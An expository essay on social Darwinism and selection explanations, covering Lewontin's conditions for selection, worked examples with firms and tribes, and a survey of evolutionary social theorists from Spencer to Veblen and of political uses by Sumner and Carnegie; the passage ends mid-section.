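# Social Darwinism and the standing of selection explanations in social science

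## What a selection explanation is, and four things called social Darwinism

Social Darwinism is a label for a loose set of doctrines in which writers apply, or claim to apply, Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection to politics and social life. Histories of the subject mostly cover the 1860s to the 1940s, when writers used such ideas to defend free markets, empire, war and eugenics (policies meant to change a population's heredity by controlling who has children). Hardly anyone has ever claimed the label. Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, notes that critics applied it to their opponents, and that the opponents varied over time. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, sets out to explain how a seemingly neutral description became an indictment.

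A selection explanation is the much narrower claim that a practice, or a type of firm or institution, is common because it survived or spread better than the alternatives. Some economists and anthropologists use such explanations, as do people who argue that competition will select for AI systems and for institutions that no longer need people. Many social scientists distrust selection explanations in general. Hodgson suspects that this is partly because they fear the label "social Darwinism", though he concedes that the strength of this fear is hard to measure.

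### The three conditions

Perhaps the most cited short statement of how selection works comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Put in terms general enough for firms as well as finches, it has three parts:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Retention: the differences last over time, or pass from parents to offspring.
3. Differential survival or spread: members with some variants survive, grow or multiply faster than members with others.

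Lewontin's own version of the second condition was stricter. It required a correlation between the fitness of parents and the fitness of their offspring, where fitness is roughly the rate at which a type survives and reproduces. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is too strict, because offspring have to inherit the trait but not the advantage it gave their parents. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has.

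Lewontin deliberately left two things off the list. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission will do as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria can grow in more broth than either could use, without competing for resources, and selection will still increase the share of the strain that divides faster. But Lewontin was blunt that the principle could apply more widely than the evidence showed. He wrote that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection among populations, species and communities, but almost no direct verification.

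### A hundred firms

Suppose an industry has 100 firms, all the same size. Fifty of them use a practice that lets them grow 10% a year. The other fifty don't use it and grow 5%. No firm copies another, none closes, and no new firms enter.

After 20 years, each firm with the practice has grown to 1.10^20, or about 6.7, times its original size, and each firm without it to 1.05^20, or about 2.7, times. If every firm began with one unit of output, the first group produces about 336 units and the second about 133, so firms with the practice account for roughly 72% of output. That share is 61% after ten years and 91% after fifty.

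The yearly change has a simple form. If *p* is the share of output that comes from firms with the practice, then over one year that share rises by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.10 − 1.05) ÷ (1.10*p* + 1.05(1 − *p*))

In the first year this comes to about 1.2 percentage points. The product *p*(1 − *p*) measures variation, and it is zero when every firm has the practice or none does. The difference between 1.10 and 1.05 is the differential growth. Retention carries one year's gain into the next. If all the firms drew lots every January to decide who used the practice, the expected share would go back to half each time.

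The industry's average growth rate also climbs, from 7.5% to about 8.6%, even though no firm changed its ways. Someone looking only at the totals might wrongly conclude that firms were learning. No gene is involved, and the firms that lost share still more than doubled in size. The arithmetic is the same whether the practice is careful bookkeeping or dumping untreated waste in the river at the neighbours' expense.

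A strict reader can deny that this is natural selection, because the firms grow but do not reproduce. If we count firms instead of output, the split stays at fifty-fifty. In one of Godfrey-Smith's test cases, disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A and nobody reproduces. The mix changes, but he largely agrees with those who call such culling only a part of natural selection. In another, every individual splits into two, but type A does so sooner. Each individual has the same number of offspring, yet A takes over because it increases faster per unit of time, and he counts this as a clear case of natural selection. The firms resemble the second case if we count output, or if we count factories whose profits build more factories run the same way. Someone who wants to reserve the term "natural selection" for things that breed can do so without affecting the explanation.

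It also does not matter whether managers picked the practice deliberately. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, although he grants that selection may explain less when variation is not random. If the slower firms had noticed what was happening and switched, imitation and choice would be most of the explanation.

The example assumes that the practice causes the faster growth, which a real case would have to establish. The fast-growing firms might be nearer a port, or luckier. Biologists use "drift" to mean random change in the frequency of traits that don't affect fitness, and the political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, treats drift as something like the default hypothesis that a selection explanation has to improve on.

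### Claims that resemble it

Several other kinds of claim sound like selection explanations and have often appeared alongside them. The same example of a hundred firms can illustrate the differences.

A stage theory holds that all societies pass through the same ordered stages. For example, *every economy moves from the workshop to the factory to the corporation, and the practice arrives with the corporation.* This requires no variants and no competition between them, so a single isolated society could go through the whole sequence. Stage theories and selection explanations are easy to confuse because Victorian writers called both "evolution". Hodgson (2004), in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, says that the passing references to struggle and fitness in the famous evolutionary works of Henry Maine, Edward Tylor and Lewis Henry Morgan from the 1860s and 1870s showed no deep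 commitment to Darwin's theory.

Biological determinism is the claim that inherited biology fixes people's behaviour or social position. An example would be "The fast firms grew because their owners come from naturally gifted families." The three conditions do not imply this claim, and the career of Lewontin, who wrote them down, is some evidence that a person can accept them and reject biological determinism. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) describes his 1972 paper on human genetic diversity as one foray in his battle against biological determinism.

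A functional explanation accounts for an institution by its good effects on the society or group that has it. *Firms keep to the practice because it holds the industry steady.* This kind of explanation can overlap with a selection explanation. A practice's good effects do not by themselves bring it about, and selection is one way to explain how they could contribute. Perhaps industries without the practice collapsed and those with it survived. But a selection explanation does not require any benefit to the group, as the firms with the waste pipe show.

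The last of these claims, the survival-to-merit inference, has had the most political influence. It is the step from "this won out" to "this is better" or "this should win". *The practice took 72% of the market, so it is the superior practice and the government should leave it alone.* The phrase "survival of the fittest", which the English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined in 1864 and Darwin later adopted, makes this step easy to take because "fittest" sounds like praise, though it means best suited to the conditions. A new tax or a river inspector might reverse the two growth rates, and then the other firms would be the fittest.

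That selection has produced an outcome does not show that the outcome is morally acceptable, let alone superior. Lewontin describes a tumour as natural selection among cells, in which some types escape the body's controls, reproduce very fast and crowd out the normal ones, yet nobody concludes that the cancer deserves to win. The philosopher William James had this inference from survival to merit in mind when he called the worship of bare survival "the strangest intellectual stopping place ever proposed by one man to another". Hofstadter quotes the line at the head of the last chapter of *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, the 1944 book that made the label famous. Hodgson disagrees with Hofstadter about a good deal, but he also rejects the inference.

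### Four meanings of the label

Critics have used "social Darwinism" for at least four different things.

The most familiar meaning today is a biological defence of laissez-faire, the policy of leaving economic life to private exchange with little state action. The usual example is the Yale professor William Graham Sumner. He held that the progress of civilisation depends on selection, and that selection depends on "the workings of unrestricted competition", a phrase the reference article *Social Darwinism* takes from Hofstadter. The historian Robert Bannister traces the term to French and Italian socialists and social scientists around 1880. One of them, Émile Gautier, was already using it against people who cited Darwin to justify capitalist competition.

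Social Darwinism has also meant a doctrine of struggle between nations or races, in which war or conquest sorts the strong from the weak. According to Leonard, people rarely used the term before Hofstadter, and when they did, they ordinarily meant this. This sense is hard to reconcile with the laissez-faire one, because Spencer and Sumner celebrated competition in the market but opposed imperialism and war. O'Connell and Ruse's *Social Darwinism* (2021) covers both senses, with special emphasis on the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie in its account of America and on Friedrich von Bernhardi, the general who wrote *Germany and the Next War*, in its account of Germany.

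A third use of the term is for eugenics. In 1906 the American sociologist Lester Ward agreed to comment on a conference paper called "Social Darwinism" and prepared to discuss race struggle. The paper, by D. Collin Wells and published in 1907, was about eugenics. Unusually, Wells was in favour of what he called social Darwinism. Hodgson quotes his definition, which begins with variation, struggle and the survival of forms better fitted to a given environment. Most scientists could have accepted that part, but in the same sentence Wells adds "the maintenance of racial efficiency only by incessant struggle and ruthless elimination", which turns a description of a process into a programme.

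Wells was an individualist who argued against trade unions and socialism, so in his case eugenics and laissez-faire went together, but often they did not. In a separate essay on eugenics, Leonard lists progressive reformers, among them the economists Irving Fisher and John R. Commons, who invoked eugenic ideas to justify labour and immigration laws. These reformers wanted the state to do more, so it would be wrong to call them social Darwinists in the laissez-faire sense.

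The last and broadest meaning is any use of variation and selection to explain society. The sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the term this meaning in 1932. Social Darwinism in this sense requires no view about markets, races or breeding.

In a 1950 article that Hodgson discusses, Gloria McConnaughey asked whether Darwin was a social Darwinist. She answered yes if the term means applying natural selection to ethical and social problems, and no if it means imperialism, racism and opposition to social reform. The four meanings do not quite cover every recorded use of the term. In 1932 the biologist S. J. Holmes applied it to ideas of mutual aid, self-sacrifice and cooperation, which is close to the reverse of what most readers would now expect.

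The example of the hundred firms fits only the fourth meaning, because it uses variation and selection to explain a social outcome. It does not defend laissez-faire, since it contains no biology and recommends no policy; an environmental regulator could use the same arithmetic to argue for stepping in before the polluters dominate the industry. It involves no nations, races or fighting, and has nothing to do with who has children. A writer could turn it into social Darwinism of the first kind by adding that market growth obeys a law of nature and that governments should not interfere with such laws. Both claims would need separate arguments, because the growth arithmetic supports neither.

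Darwin's theory and social Darwinism are still connected by more than a name. According to Diane Paul, few professional historians believe either that the theory leads directly to social Darwinism and eugenics or that it is entirely unrelated to them. The nature of the link remains in dispute.

### The positions in dispute

Some people have held that selection explains society and should also guide policy. Wells held this view, and Sumner seems to in his remark about civilisation and competition. The position requires the inference from survival to merit, or an equivalent premise.

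Others hold that selection can be used to explain social change but not to decide what to do about it. Hodgson, a leading defender of this view, calls it generalized Darwinism. The programme applies variation, selection and retention to social entities such as habits, routines and institutions without reducing them to biology. For example, someone could use selection to explain how a practice took over an industry and still vote to ban it.

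A third group thinks that past uses of selection explanations have discredited them, and that after eugenics and two world wars social science should avoid them. This is a judgement about the explanations' dangers and associations, so it could be right even if some of them are true.

The remaining position is that selection explanations fail as science, however people have used them. Sceptics point to differences between cultures and biological populations, such as human foresight. Hofstadter did not separate the last two positions. He regarded biological explanations of society as dangerous and, Leonard reports, also called ideas like the survival of the fittest "utterly useless" for understanding it. The two charges need different evidence, because showing that an explanation has been abused does not show that it is false, or vice versa.

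Bagg doesn't fit neatly into any of these camps. He thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to human culture at some level of abstraction, but he denies that social scientists should therefore change how they work. He argues that too many pressures act on any one practice, that controlled experiments are rarely possible, and that when a selection hypothesis does hold up, it tends to be a rewording of what historians already knew. If he is right, a selection explanation can be true and harmless but still of little use.

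## Evolutionary theories of society from Spencer to Veblen

By 1875 most educated people in Europe and America accepted evolution, and over the next few decades writers applied it to religion, philosophy and politics. People called most of these theories Darwinian, which is misleading, as Bowler (2009) explains in *Evolution, Society, and Culture, 1875-1925*. Scientists of the late nineteenth century doubted natural selection even more than they had in the 1860s, and readers tended to assume that any theory involving struggle came from Darwin. Some of the best-known theories of social evolution don't involve selection, and others combine it with other ideas.

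### Spencer: effort, early death and war

Herbert Spencer trained as an engineer during Britain's industrial boom, worked for a while as a journalist, and wrote full time from 1853. Macmillan's *Social Evolution*, a short introduction to his work, dates his essay "Progress: Its Law and Cause" to 1857, two years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His general law, which described the direction of change but not its cause, was that things develop from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. In a small band nearly everyone does the same few jobs, whereas a modern nation has farmers, judges and shipowners who depend on one another.

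Spencer had already proposed a cause in 1852, in an essay on population that The Victorian Web reprints. He started from Thomas Malthus's claim that people multiply faster than food. Shortage, he argued, forces people to work and think harder, so the farmer has to study chemistry, the manufacturer has to improve his machines, and the mother has to economise. He believed that faculties grow with exercise, so a population that had to use its intelligence for many generations would become more intelligent. He added a second process, in which some people fail to respond to the pressure and "only those who do advance under it eventually survive". Families and races that hardship did not stimulate were, he wrote, "on the high road to extinction", and his example was Ireland, where famine had recently killed about a million people.

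Spencer saw the struggle for existence as a temporary discipline. He believed that sperm cells and brains consisted of much the same material, so a body could produce more of one only by producing less of the other. As brains grew, fertility would fall until each couple raised two children on average and the pressure of population disappeared. Making a living would then take no more than "a normal and pleasurable activity".

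A commentary on The Victorian Web argues that Spencer's essay does state the mechanism of natural selection, though only for humans and in a Lamarckian setting, which assumes that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired through effort or habit. Even if nobody died early, Spencer's people would still improve, because hardship would exercise their minds and their children would inherit the gains. Without that inheritance, early deaths could still raise the average, but only to the extent that the survivors had been born different. Spencer conflated the two processes. Bowler thinks that Spencer aimed less to eliminate the unfit than to make everyone fitter, and calls the result "more social Lamarckism than social Darwinism".

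The Lamarckian half of Spencer's theory has not held up as biology. Mesoudi (2011) recounts in *Cultural Evolution* that August Weismann and other experimenters cut off rodents' tails and found that the offspring still grew whole ones. People do pass on acquired skills by teaching, but Spencer did not distinguish this from biological inheritance.

Selection plays a larger part in Spencer's later sociology. In *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 2* (1898), he contrasts a militant type of society, organised for war, with an industrial type, organised around voluntary exchange. He derives the militant type by imagining pairs of societies that differ in only one respect. If every able man fights in one tribe and only some do in the other, the first will usually win. A society that makes its women, slaves or serfs work solely to supply the fighters will beat one that lets its workers keep their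 produce. Close organisation and a single command are also advantages in war. A society with all these traits is a despotism in which the state owns the citizen, everyone has a fixed rank, and private associations hardly exist. It also makes its own supplies, because war might cut off trade. Spencer says explicitly that "survival of the fittest" among societies produces this type.

By the same reasoning, Spencer thought selection would favour the opposite traits once the danger of war had gone. Of two peaceful societies, the one that better protects life, liberty and property will prosper more and gradually replace the other. He also argues in *The Principles of Sociology, vol. 2* that a society which lets its "superior" members keep everything they earn will raise more of their children than a society that takes part of their earnings for the "inferior", and will eventually outgrow that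 society. He therefore expected nearly all public bodies except the courts to disappear from a fully industrial society. State schools and poor relief would go, but private charity could stay, and he thought it would do good on the whole.

These arguments have the form of selection explanations. Societies differ in how they are organised, sons maintain the structure by inheriting their fathers' ranks and trades, and war or economic growth determines which societies spread. Selection leads to despotism when it works through war and to liberty when it works through economic growth.

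Spencer's evidence is much weaker than his logic. He lists warlike peoples who have some of the traits he predicts for the militant type, but this does not show that societies without those traits died out. As Spencer himself describes, a war leader who becomes a peacetime ruler may go on giving orders, which would produce the same pattern without selection among societies. He has almost no cases of the industrial type, and he concedes that its nature is "nowhere more than very partially exemplified". His argument against public aid rests on two imaginary societies and assumes that high earners have better children, that they will have more of them if untaxed, and that the money does nothing useful when the state spends it. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with his 1852 view that larger brains make people less fertile.

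Mesoudi oversimplifies Spencer by presenting him as a believer in inevitable progress up a ladder of increasing complexity. Spencer denied this view several times in *The Principles of Sociology*. He remarked that "retrogression has been as frequent as progression" (included in the collection of extracts *Herbert Spencer (1820-1903)*), and in the work's concluding pages he wrote that there is "no uniform ascent from lower to higher". But he also thought evolution inevitable for human societies taken together, if not for each of them. In Bowler's reading, which seems fair, Spencer's social evolution was a branching tree in principle, but in practice he saw a main line that led to modern industrial civilisation.

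### Tylor and Morgan: stages without selection

The ladder fits the anthropologists better. Edward Tylor, the leading British anthropologist of the time, ranked all living cultures in a single order with Europeans at the top and treated the order as a history. Despite its title, his *Researches into the Early History of Mankind* (1865) was a study of living peoples, whom he took as evidence of what the ancestors of Europeans had been like. Lewis Henry Morgan, an American who worked on languages and kinship, set out seven stages in *Ancient Society* (1877): lower, middle and upper savagery; lower, middle and upper barbarism; and civilisation. He put Aboriginal Australians in middle savagery, and both the "Village Indians" of Central America and the ancient Britons in middle barbarism.

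According to Bowler, both men thought the order of the stages followed from how the human mind comes to understand its surroundings, although Morgan gave more weight to material conditions. This resembles the growth of a child more than natural selection. Mesoudi, who is harsher, complains that such theories specify no process at all, and that in them societies "somehow magically jump" to the next stage once they have the right inventions. He adds that ideas and tools travel between societies, which makes it hard to treat each society as a self-contained whole with its own stage.

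Selection could produce a sequence like Morgan's even if many societies never passed from one stage to the next. Suppose that peoples with iron weapons kept conquering peoples without them. An archaeologist might then find iron following bronze or stone in region after region, but many of the earlier societies would have been destroyed or absorbed by their neighbours before they reached the next stage. The sequence would depend on which peoples won, and a region with different resources or neighbours might show a different one.

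Stage theorists had to explain why some peoples had advanced further than others, and a biological answer was tempting. Tylor at first assumed that all humans have the same mental capacity, but later doubted it. Morgan accepted that people who still lived in "savagery" were intellectually inferior to Europeans. Spencer had argued similarly in 1852, when he listed average skull capacities of 75 cubic inches for Australians and 96 for the English and presented the difference as growth "from the savage state" to civilisation. But he was only comparing living populations, which is evidence of change over time only if one already believes that some of them are relics of the others' past.

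### Darwin on tribes and on the weak

Darwin left human origins out of the *Origin* and took them up in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he asked how selection could have favoured courage and sympathy. Within a single tribe, selection should work against bravery, because a man who readily risks his life for his comrades will often die young and leave no children, while a cautious man survives and has a family.

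Part of Darwin's answer was group selection, in which groups with more cooperative members outlast others. He argued that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another and sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes, and that the general standard of morality would rise as tribes supplanted one another. He added that people also help because they expect help in return and because they care about praise and blame.

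A small calculation with two tribes of 100 people shows how this can work. The first tribe has 80 helpers and 20 shirkers, and the second has 20 helpers and 80 shirkers. Helping puts the helper at a disadvantage, so shirkers leave slightly more descendants within each tribe, but the tribe with many helpers wins more fights and feeds itself better. If the first tribe's helpers multiply by 1.4 over a generation and its shirkers by 1.5, while the second tribe's helpers multiply by 0.8 and its shirkers by 0.9, the first tribe will have 112 helpers and 30 shirkers, and the second will have 16 helpers and 72 shirkers. The helpers' share falls from 80% to 79% in the first tribe and from 20% to 18% in the second, but rises from 50% to 56% across the two tribes combined.

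The helpers' gain would not last on its own, because the first tribe would soon make up almost the whole population and shirkers would keep gaining inside it. For helpers to keep their share of the population, something has to keep the groups different from one another, such as new tribes splitting off along family lines or punishment of shirkers.

In 1868 the English essayist W. R. Greg argued in *Fraser's Magazine* that natural selection, which he called a "righteous and salutary law", had stopped working within civilised societies. Evolving Thoughts' *Natural selection fails with Man* (2009) reprints the article. Greg thought that selection still operated between races and nations, and he assumed that the winners there were the better people. Among individuals, however, he thought that security of life and property had suspended it. He complained that people now owed their survival and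 their families to fortune rather than merit, and that the survivors included both those "emasculated by luxury" and those "damaged by want".

Darwin drew on Greg's article in the passage of the *Descent* that his critics quote most. He wrote that the weak soon die among "savages", while civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate against smallpox, so the weak survive and have children. He added that nobody who has bred domestic animals will doubt that this must be highly injurious to the human race. If the quotation stops there, it reads like a case for withdrawing help.

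In the sentences that follow, Darwin argues against neglecting the weak. He explains the urge to help the helpless as a by-product of the instinct of sympathy, whose origin he had just traced. People could not suppress their sympathy, even for hard, rational reasons, without damaging "the noblest part of our nature". A surgeon can harden himself during an operation because he knows that he is acting for the patient's good, but deliberately neglecting the weak would do a certain and great evil now for a benefit that might never come. Darwin concludes that we must put up with the bad effects of their survival.

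Darwin accepted most of Greg's biology, including the belief that some members of society were "inferior" and that their children would be too. But he rejected the policy for a moral reason, which did not depend on showing that the biology was wrong.

Darwin then listed checks on the process, such as the weaker members of society marrying less often, and warned that a nation would decline if the checks failed. "We must remember that progress is no invariable rule," he wrote. Evolving Thoughts takes him to mean that selection still acts on civilised people but guarantees neither progress nor decline. According to Bowler, Darwin did worry that charity would harm the race, but was surprised when a newspaper accused him of justifying Napoleon and cheating tradesmen.

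### Kropotkin's case for cooperation

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought that Darwin's followers had adopted his idea of struggle but neglected what he wrote about sympathy. In 1888, the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. Kropotkin answered in articles that became *Mutual Aid: A Factor of Evolution* (1902).

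As a young man, Kropotkin travelled in eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, expecting to see fierce competition between animals of the same species, but he saw very little. Snowstorms, frosts and floods killed huge numbers of animals, and the survivors tended to live in herds and flocks. He therefore distinguished two kinds of struggle, one against other members of the species for food and the other against hard conditions. Darwin had meant the phrase "struggle for existence" to cover both, and Mesoudi quotes Darwin's example of a plant at the edge of a desert that struggles for life against the drought. Where weather and predators cause most deaths, animals that migrate together, warn one another or defend their young in common will survive better than solitary ones. Kropotkin concluded that the most sociable species were usually the most numerous and had the best prospects of further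 progress.

Kropotkin's argument about cooperation is Darwinian. Animals vary in how much they cooperate, they inherit the tendency, and a harsh environment removes more of those that lack it. But he was less careful than Darwin about cheats, animals that take help and give none. He mostly treated a benefit to the species as enough to explain a habit, and did not work out why cheats would not leave the most offspring.

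The second half of Kropotkin's *Mutual Aid* deals with people, from village communities to medieval guilds and free cities, and selection explains less there. By Kropotkin's own account, centralised states crushed many of these institutions from the sixteenth century onwards, so if survival is the measure, the states were more successful. He pointed out that mutual aid kept returning in new forms, such as trade unions and lifeboat associations. This is fairly good evidence that people have a lasting disposition to cooperate, but it does not show that cooperative institutions outcompete coercive ones.

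### Selection among customs and institutions

The theories so far mostly concern the survival of people, animals or whole societies. Darwin hinted in the *Descent* that selection could also act on language. He repeated the philologist Max Müller's remark that words and grammatical forms struggle for life in every language, with the shorter and easier ones prevailing. A word can disappear without harm to the people who used it. Several writers tried to extend this kind of selection to customs, laws and institutions. *Learning From Early Attempts to Generalize Darwinian Principles to Social Evolution* (Hodgson, 2009) traces how far each of them got.

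Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, was among the first to apply "natural selection" and "inheritance" to political society, a purpose he stated in the subtitle of *Physics and Politics* (1872). He argued mainly that early nations needed discipline above all, so those with binding customs and a habit of obedience defeated those without. In his view, the same customs then made it hard for the winners to change, which is why most nations had stopped progressing. He held that the strongest nations tend to prevail and that in certain respects the strongest tend to be the best, a qualified inference from survival to merit.

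Customs matter a great deal in Bagehot's theory, but Hodgson points out that Bagehot saw nations as the competitors. Sidney Webb, the Fabian socialist, similarly wrote in 1889 that "the units selected are not individuals but societies". He mentioned competition for raw materials and markets but did not otherwise explain how the selection happened.

Hodgson has a more basic objection to these early writers. If one nation defeats another because its soldiers are healthier, the nation's success is only the sum of its members' advantages. We could describe this as the survival of healthy individuals, and the word "social" would add nothing. To show that selection acts on something social, a theorist has to identify a thing that can persist or vanish while the people survive.

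In *Darwinism and Politics* (1889), the Scottish philosopher David Ritchie argued that language and institutions let people transmit experience "quite independently of the continuity of race". In an essay added to the second edition in 1891, he applied variation, heredity and selection to institutions themselves, and in 1896 he wrote that a natural selection "of ideas, customs, institutions" was going on irrespective of the selection of individuals and races. Hodgson thinks this may be the first explicit statement of the idea in English. Hodgson advocates the same programme and so has some reason to look for precursors, but Ritchie's wording leaves little room for another reading.

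Ritchie was also careful about where the analogy with biology breaks down:

- Natural selection in the biological sense works through death. People can drop a custom and live on, as British gentlemen did when they gave up duelling.
- Customs and institutions can pass from one people to another and long outlive the people who invented them. Roman law is an obvious case.
- One person can belong to a family, a church and a nation at once. What helps one of them to survive may damage another, so selection at different levels can pull in different directions.
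- People copy habits by imitation, with some awareness of what they are doing, so deliberate change plays a part that it does not play in the evolution of finches.

The British zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan accepted Weismann's argument that children do not inherit what their parents acquire. This implied that the human body and brain could hardly have changed much in the last thousand years, although human achievements had changed beyond recognition. In 1896 he proposed that "evolution has been transferred from the organism to the environment". Each generation stores up books, inventions and traditions, and the next adapts to them with no greater natural ability than its ancestors had. Unlike Spencer's theory, Lloyd Morgan's could explain technological progress without assuming that brains had improved.

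Lloyd Morgan did not describe the contents of his stored-up environment as competing. The American economist Thorstein Veblen took that step, and Hodgson finds circumstantial evidence that Veblen met Lloyd Morgan in Chicago in 1896. Veblen seems to have known nothing of Ritchie's work. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he wrote that the evolution of social structure "has been a process of natural selection of institutions". By institutions he meant, roughly, a community's settled habits of thought, including those about property, rank and what a respectable person buys.

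In Veblen's theory, institutions both result from selection and influence it. When economic life changes, for example because new machinery changes how people work, the habits of thought that better suit the new conditions tend to spread. The surviving institutions then favour people of a certain temperament and push everyone else to adapt, which changes the conditions in which later habits have to survive. A society that admires warriors gives aggressive men wealth and influence, and these men in turn sustain that admiration.

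This gave Veblen a very different attitude to success from Greg's. Institutions are products of past circumstances, and circumstances have changed by the time they are established, so they never quite fit the present. Veblen answered the conservative claim that whatever is, is right by saying that natural selection, applied to human institutions, gives the axiom "Whatever is, is wrong." He was exaggerating for effect, and he did write of progress in institutions and character. But his underlying point is sound, because selection can only favour what worked under earlier conditions.

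Veblen used selection to explain society, but he rejected biological determinism. In 1909 he wrote that if people acted solely on the propensities of "hereditary human nature", "there would be no institutions and no culture".

In *Societal Evolution* (1915), Albert Galloway Keller, a student of William Graham Sumner at Yale, made the period's most systematic attempt to apply Darwin's theory to society. He adopted Sumner's concept of folkways, the everyday customs of a group, and treated them as the material from which all institutions grow. He argued that folkways meet Darwin's conditions because they vary, tradition preserves them as people imitate their elders, and selection sorts them, partly through conflict between groups and partly through deliberate choice. Keller insisted that social selection "is selection and not merely like it".

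Few people took up this work. Ritchie died in 1903, and Hodgson finds that hardly any of his or Veblen's followers pursued the selection of institutions. Readers of *The Theory of the Leisure Class* mostly remember its account of conspicuous consumption. The work was neglected partly because none of these writers defined variation, selection or retention rigorously, and they said little about how a given institution wins. They also failed to separate the thing that succeeds or fails from the thing that people copy. In the example of the hundred firms, the firm grows or shrinks, while the practice lasts from year to year and might spread to other firms. Without that distinction, one cannot tell whether a practice spread because firms that had it grew or because other firms imitated them.

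The comparison below omits a good deal, but it shows that a theorist's fame was only loosely related to his use of selection. Spencer, Tylor and Morgan were the best-known social evolutionists of their day, yet Tylor and Morgan did not use selection, and Spencer relied on both selection and the inherited effects of effort. Ritchie, Veblen and Keller applied selection most precisely to social life but left almost no school.

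| Theorist | What varies | How it lasts | What selects | Is progress assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | People's skill and self-control; the organisation of societies | Lamarckian inheritance; fixed ranks and trades | Scarcity, war and economic growth | Yes overall, but not for every society |
| Tylor and Morgan | Only how far each society has advanced | Accumulated knowledge | Nothing | Yes |
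| Darwin | Sympathy, courage and intelligence | Heredity and habit | Rivalry between individuals and between tribes | No, though he thought it had happened |
| Kropotkin | Willingness to cooperate | Instinct and custom | Harsh conditions and predators | Largely, through cooperation |
| Bagehot | National customs and character | Custom and inherited habit | Conflict between nations | No, most nations stand still |
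| Ritchie | Ideas, customs and institutions | Language, teaching and imitation | Struggle among institutions, with some conscious choice | The theory does not need it |
| Veblen | Habits of thought and institutions | Shared habit | Economic change and other institutions | No, institutions lag behind conditions |
| Keller | Folkways | Tradition, through imitation | Group conflict and deliberate choice | The theory does not need it |

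## Political uses of evolutionary arguments, 1870 to 1945

Ritchie and Veblen tried to work out how selection could act on institutions, but people who used evolution in politics rarely needed that much theory. Many needed only a phrase such as "the struggle for existence", and others only the belief that talent or stupidity runs in families. A rough way to judge how much evolution contributed to a political argument is to remove it and see whether the rest still holds.

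### Sumner and Carnegie on competition

William Graham Sumner bluntly defended laissez-faire in evolutionary terms. In an essay that The American Yawp, an online history textbook, excerpts under the title *William Graham Sumner on Social Darwinism*, he argues that people must wrest a living from nature and, because the supply is meagre, compete with one another. He considers nature neutral and thinks those who work most energetically get the most from it. Under liberty, he concludes, people get what they have earned, and a government can make them more equal only by taking from those who have done better and giving to those who have done worse. Sumner allows only two options, "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest" and "not-liberty, equality, survival of the unfittest".

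Sumner's argument is not much of a selection explanation, despite its wording. He doesn't say that some people die earlier or leave more children than others, or how the winning qualities pass from one generation to the next. By "the fittest" he means the industrious, skilful and thrifty, so the phrase adds little to the claim that such people tend to get rich. The argument's moral force comes from a separate premise, that people deserve what they earn.

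Sumner calls this arrangement "the system of nature", but he also says that civil liberty changes the terms of competition. Where the law keeps the peace, he says, the man of the highest training beats the man with the heaviest fist. If he is right, the law helps determine which qualities win, and a different law might favour different ones. Sumner also points out that a man with a spade gets more food out of the ground than a man without one, and in an 1878 article he listed capital among the things a father determines for his son, along with health, talent and early training. Some people therefore get more because of what their fathers left them, which makes it harder to argue that they deserve it.

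Bannister (1970), in *The Survival of the Fittest Is Our Doctrine*, found that Sumner set the survival of the fittest against the survival of the unfittest on only two or three occasions, drew criticism for it, and avoided the tactic in his 1883 book *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other*. Sumner was also not a spokesman for business. Leonard, in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*, notes that he nearly lost his post for opposing the protective tariff, which benefited industry, and that he defended trade unions as long as workers could refuse to join.

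Andrew Carnegie is the obvious example of a businessman who did appeal to evolution. In *Wealth* (1889), he admitted that competition forces employers to economise on wages and divides society into castes that distrust each other. He thought its benefits outweighed these harms because it "insures the survival of the fittest in every department". His evidence was that goods had become better and cheaper, so that a labourer now had more comforts than a farmer a few generations earlier. This reason for favouring competition does not depend on Darwin's theory. Carnegie also argued that managerial talent must be rare because it always earns enormous rewards. Here he assumed that large fortunes come from talent and not from luck or monopoly.

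Carnegie relies slightly more on evolution in his reply to socialists. He wrote that having people work for one another, even if it were nobler, would be "not evolution, but revolution", and would first require changing human nature, which would take aeons. But this argument is about how fast society can change and does not rely on selection.

Carnegie departed from strict laissez-faire by supporting heavy taxes on large estates. He thought large inheritances usually harmed the heirs, approved of Pennsylvania's tax of one-tenth on estates, and wanted much steeper duties that would take perhaps half of a millionaire's fortune at death. He expected the prospect of the tax to push rich men to spend their money on public purposes, such as free libraries, while they were alive. His best-known line, "The man who dies thus rich dies disgraced," comes from the essay's closing pages, which History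 Matters reprints in *The Gospel According to Andrew*. Spencer had argued that a society would prosper by letting its "superior" members keep all their earnings, whereas Carnegie used Spencer's phrase while supporting a heavy tax on their estates.

### Businessmen and judges

Few other businessmen argued as Carnegie did. In 1959 the historian Irvin Wyllie reported finding very little Darwinism in what American business leaders wrote and said. According to Leonard, these leaders appealed far more often to religion, the common good, the republican tradition and Horatio Alger's stories of poor boys who succeed. In 1967 the historian R. J. Wilson extended the finding to intellectuals. He agreed that great numbers of Americans believed in competition and believed that people who failed deserved to, but he thought only a handful based those beliefs on Darwin.

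Much of the testimony that businessmen believed in the survival of the fittest comes from opponents of laissez-faire. Henry Demarest Lloyd, a critic of Standard Oil, read that a witness at a hearing on trusts had said the "weakest must go first". Lloyd presented this as the creed of the survival of the fittest and said that businessmen "practically professed" it. Bannister thinks Lloyd added the Darwinian interpretation himself.

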